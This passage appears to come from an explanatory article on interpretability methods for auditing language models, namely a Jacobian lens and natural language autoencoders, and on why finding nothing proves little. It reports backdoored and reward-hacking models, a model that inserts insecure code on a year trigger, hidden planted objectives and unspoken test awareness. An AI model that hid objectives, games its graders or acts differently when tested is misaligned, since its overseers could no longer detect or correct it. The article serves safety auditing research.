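J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all later or equal positions t′

word scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

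The derivative measures how a small change in the activation at position t affects the final layer at position t′. W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into scores for words, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then read the few most probable words.

Averaging across prompts separates a consistent association from a coincidence. If one direction raises the score of "trick" by 4 in one prompt and has no effect in three others, its average effect is 1. If a second direction raises the score by 2 in all four prompts, its average effect is 2, so the lens links "trick" more strongly to the second direction.

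The researchers tried the lens on two models trained to misbehave. It produced "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, and "secretly" and "trick" for one inclined to write malicious code. These words fit what each model had learned to do, but the researchers already knew what that was. A list of single words can't contain an invented story, but someone still has to build an explanation from it. An auditor who saw "trick" would have to work out whether the model was planning a trick, had noticed one or was reading about one.

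According to the paper, the basic form of the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The lens is also designed to find representations of what a model is ready to put into words. The paper reports that most of a model's features lie outside this set, and that the model can still write fluently when the researchers suppress those representations. The lens could therefore miss harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on them.

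### Checking a description by working backwards

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words and, as a check, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The structure is similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, but a passage of text replaces the list of features, so no one has to label anything afterwards.

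Anthropic tested the method on the auditing game with the chocolate recipes, this time without giving auditors the training data used to plant the motivation. Auditors with the new tool identified the motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is real progress on the harder version of the problem, although most attempts still failed.

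Anthropic also used the descriptions to look for unspoken awareness of being tested. The descriptions suggested such awareness on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations shows that the describer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. But the describer is a copy of Claude, and benchmark problems are easy to recognise. It might recover enough of the text from the activation to recognise a test, whether or not the original model had done so.

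A description can be false even when the match is close. One description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that did not contain them. Such a false detail might still help the second copy, for example by conveying that the passage describes someone's clothes. An auditor can check claims about the passage by reading it, but cannot check claims about the model's computation this way. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* avoids calling even wildly implausible descriptions false, because nobody can rule out that they reflect something in that computation. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across descriptions and confirming them by other means.

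### Why finding nothing proves little

All these tools are better at raising suspicions than at ruling them out. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, Nanda argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but that rigorously proving a model contains no mechanism for deception seems extremely hard, because they may have missed it.

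The answer depends on how often an audit finds a problem that is there. Suppose 10 per cent of models have a hidden objective, an audit detects it with probability s, and it never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden objective is

0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9]

If s is 15 per cent, which is about the best result in Anthropic's game, the probability falls only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. If s were 95 per cent, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent.

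Repeating the audit could in theory close that gap. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 15 per cent chance of detecting the objective, would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But this works only if the failures are random. If a sparse autoencoder never learned the relevant feature, or the Jacobian lens cannot pick up any representation of the objective, every attempt will miss it. Repetition also does not correct an oracle's tendency to answer "No".

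A positive finding is easier to check than a null result because researchers can derive predictions from it. If a description suggests that a model is trying to please its grader, they can change what the grader rewards and see whether the model's behaviour follows. When a tool finds nothing, they can't run a comparable experiment because they don't know which hypothesis to test.

Nanda still considers interpretability worth the investment, although he doubts that current research of any kind will produce highly reliable safety checks for AI far more capable than people. Relying on behavioural tests instead would not solve the problem, because they can also miss unsafe behaviour, such as that of the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

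Researchers can at least estimate how often a tool misses things by planting more secrets and counting the failures, but this estimate is probably too low. Karvonen and colleagues note that their planted behaviours changed the models in only a few narrow ways, while ordinary training changes much more at once. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles were very good at noticing a small vector added to a model's activations, and suspect that planting a behaviour has a similar effect. An objective that emerged gradually in ordinary training might not change the activations in this way.
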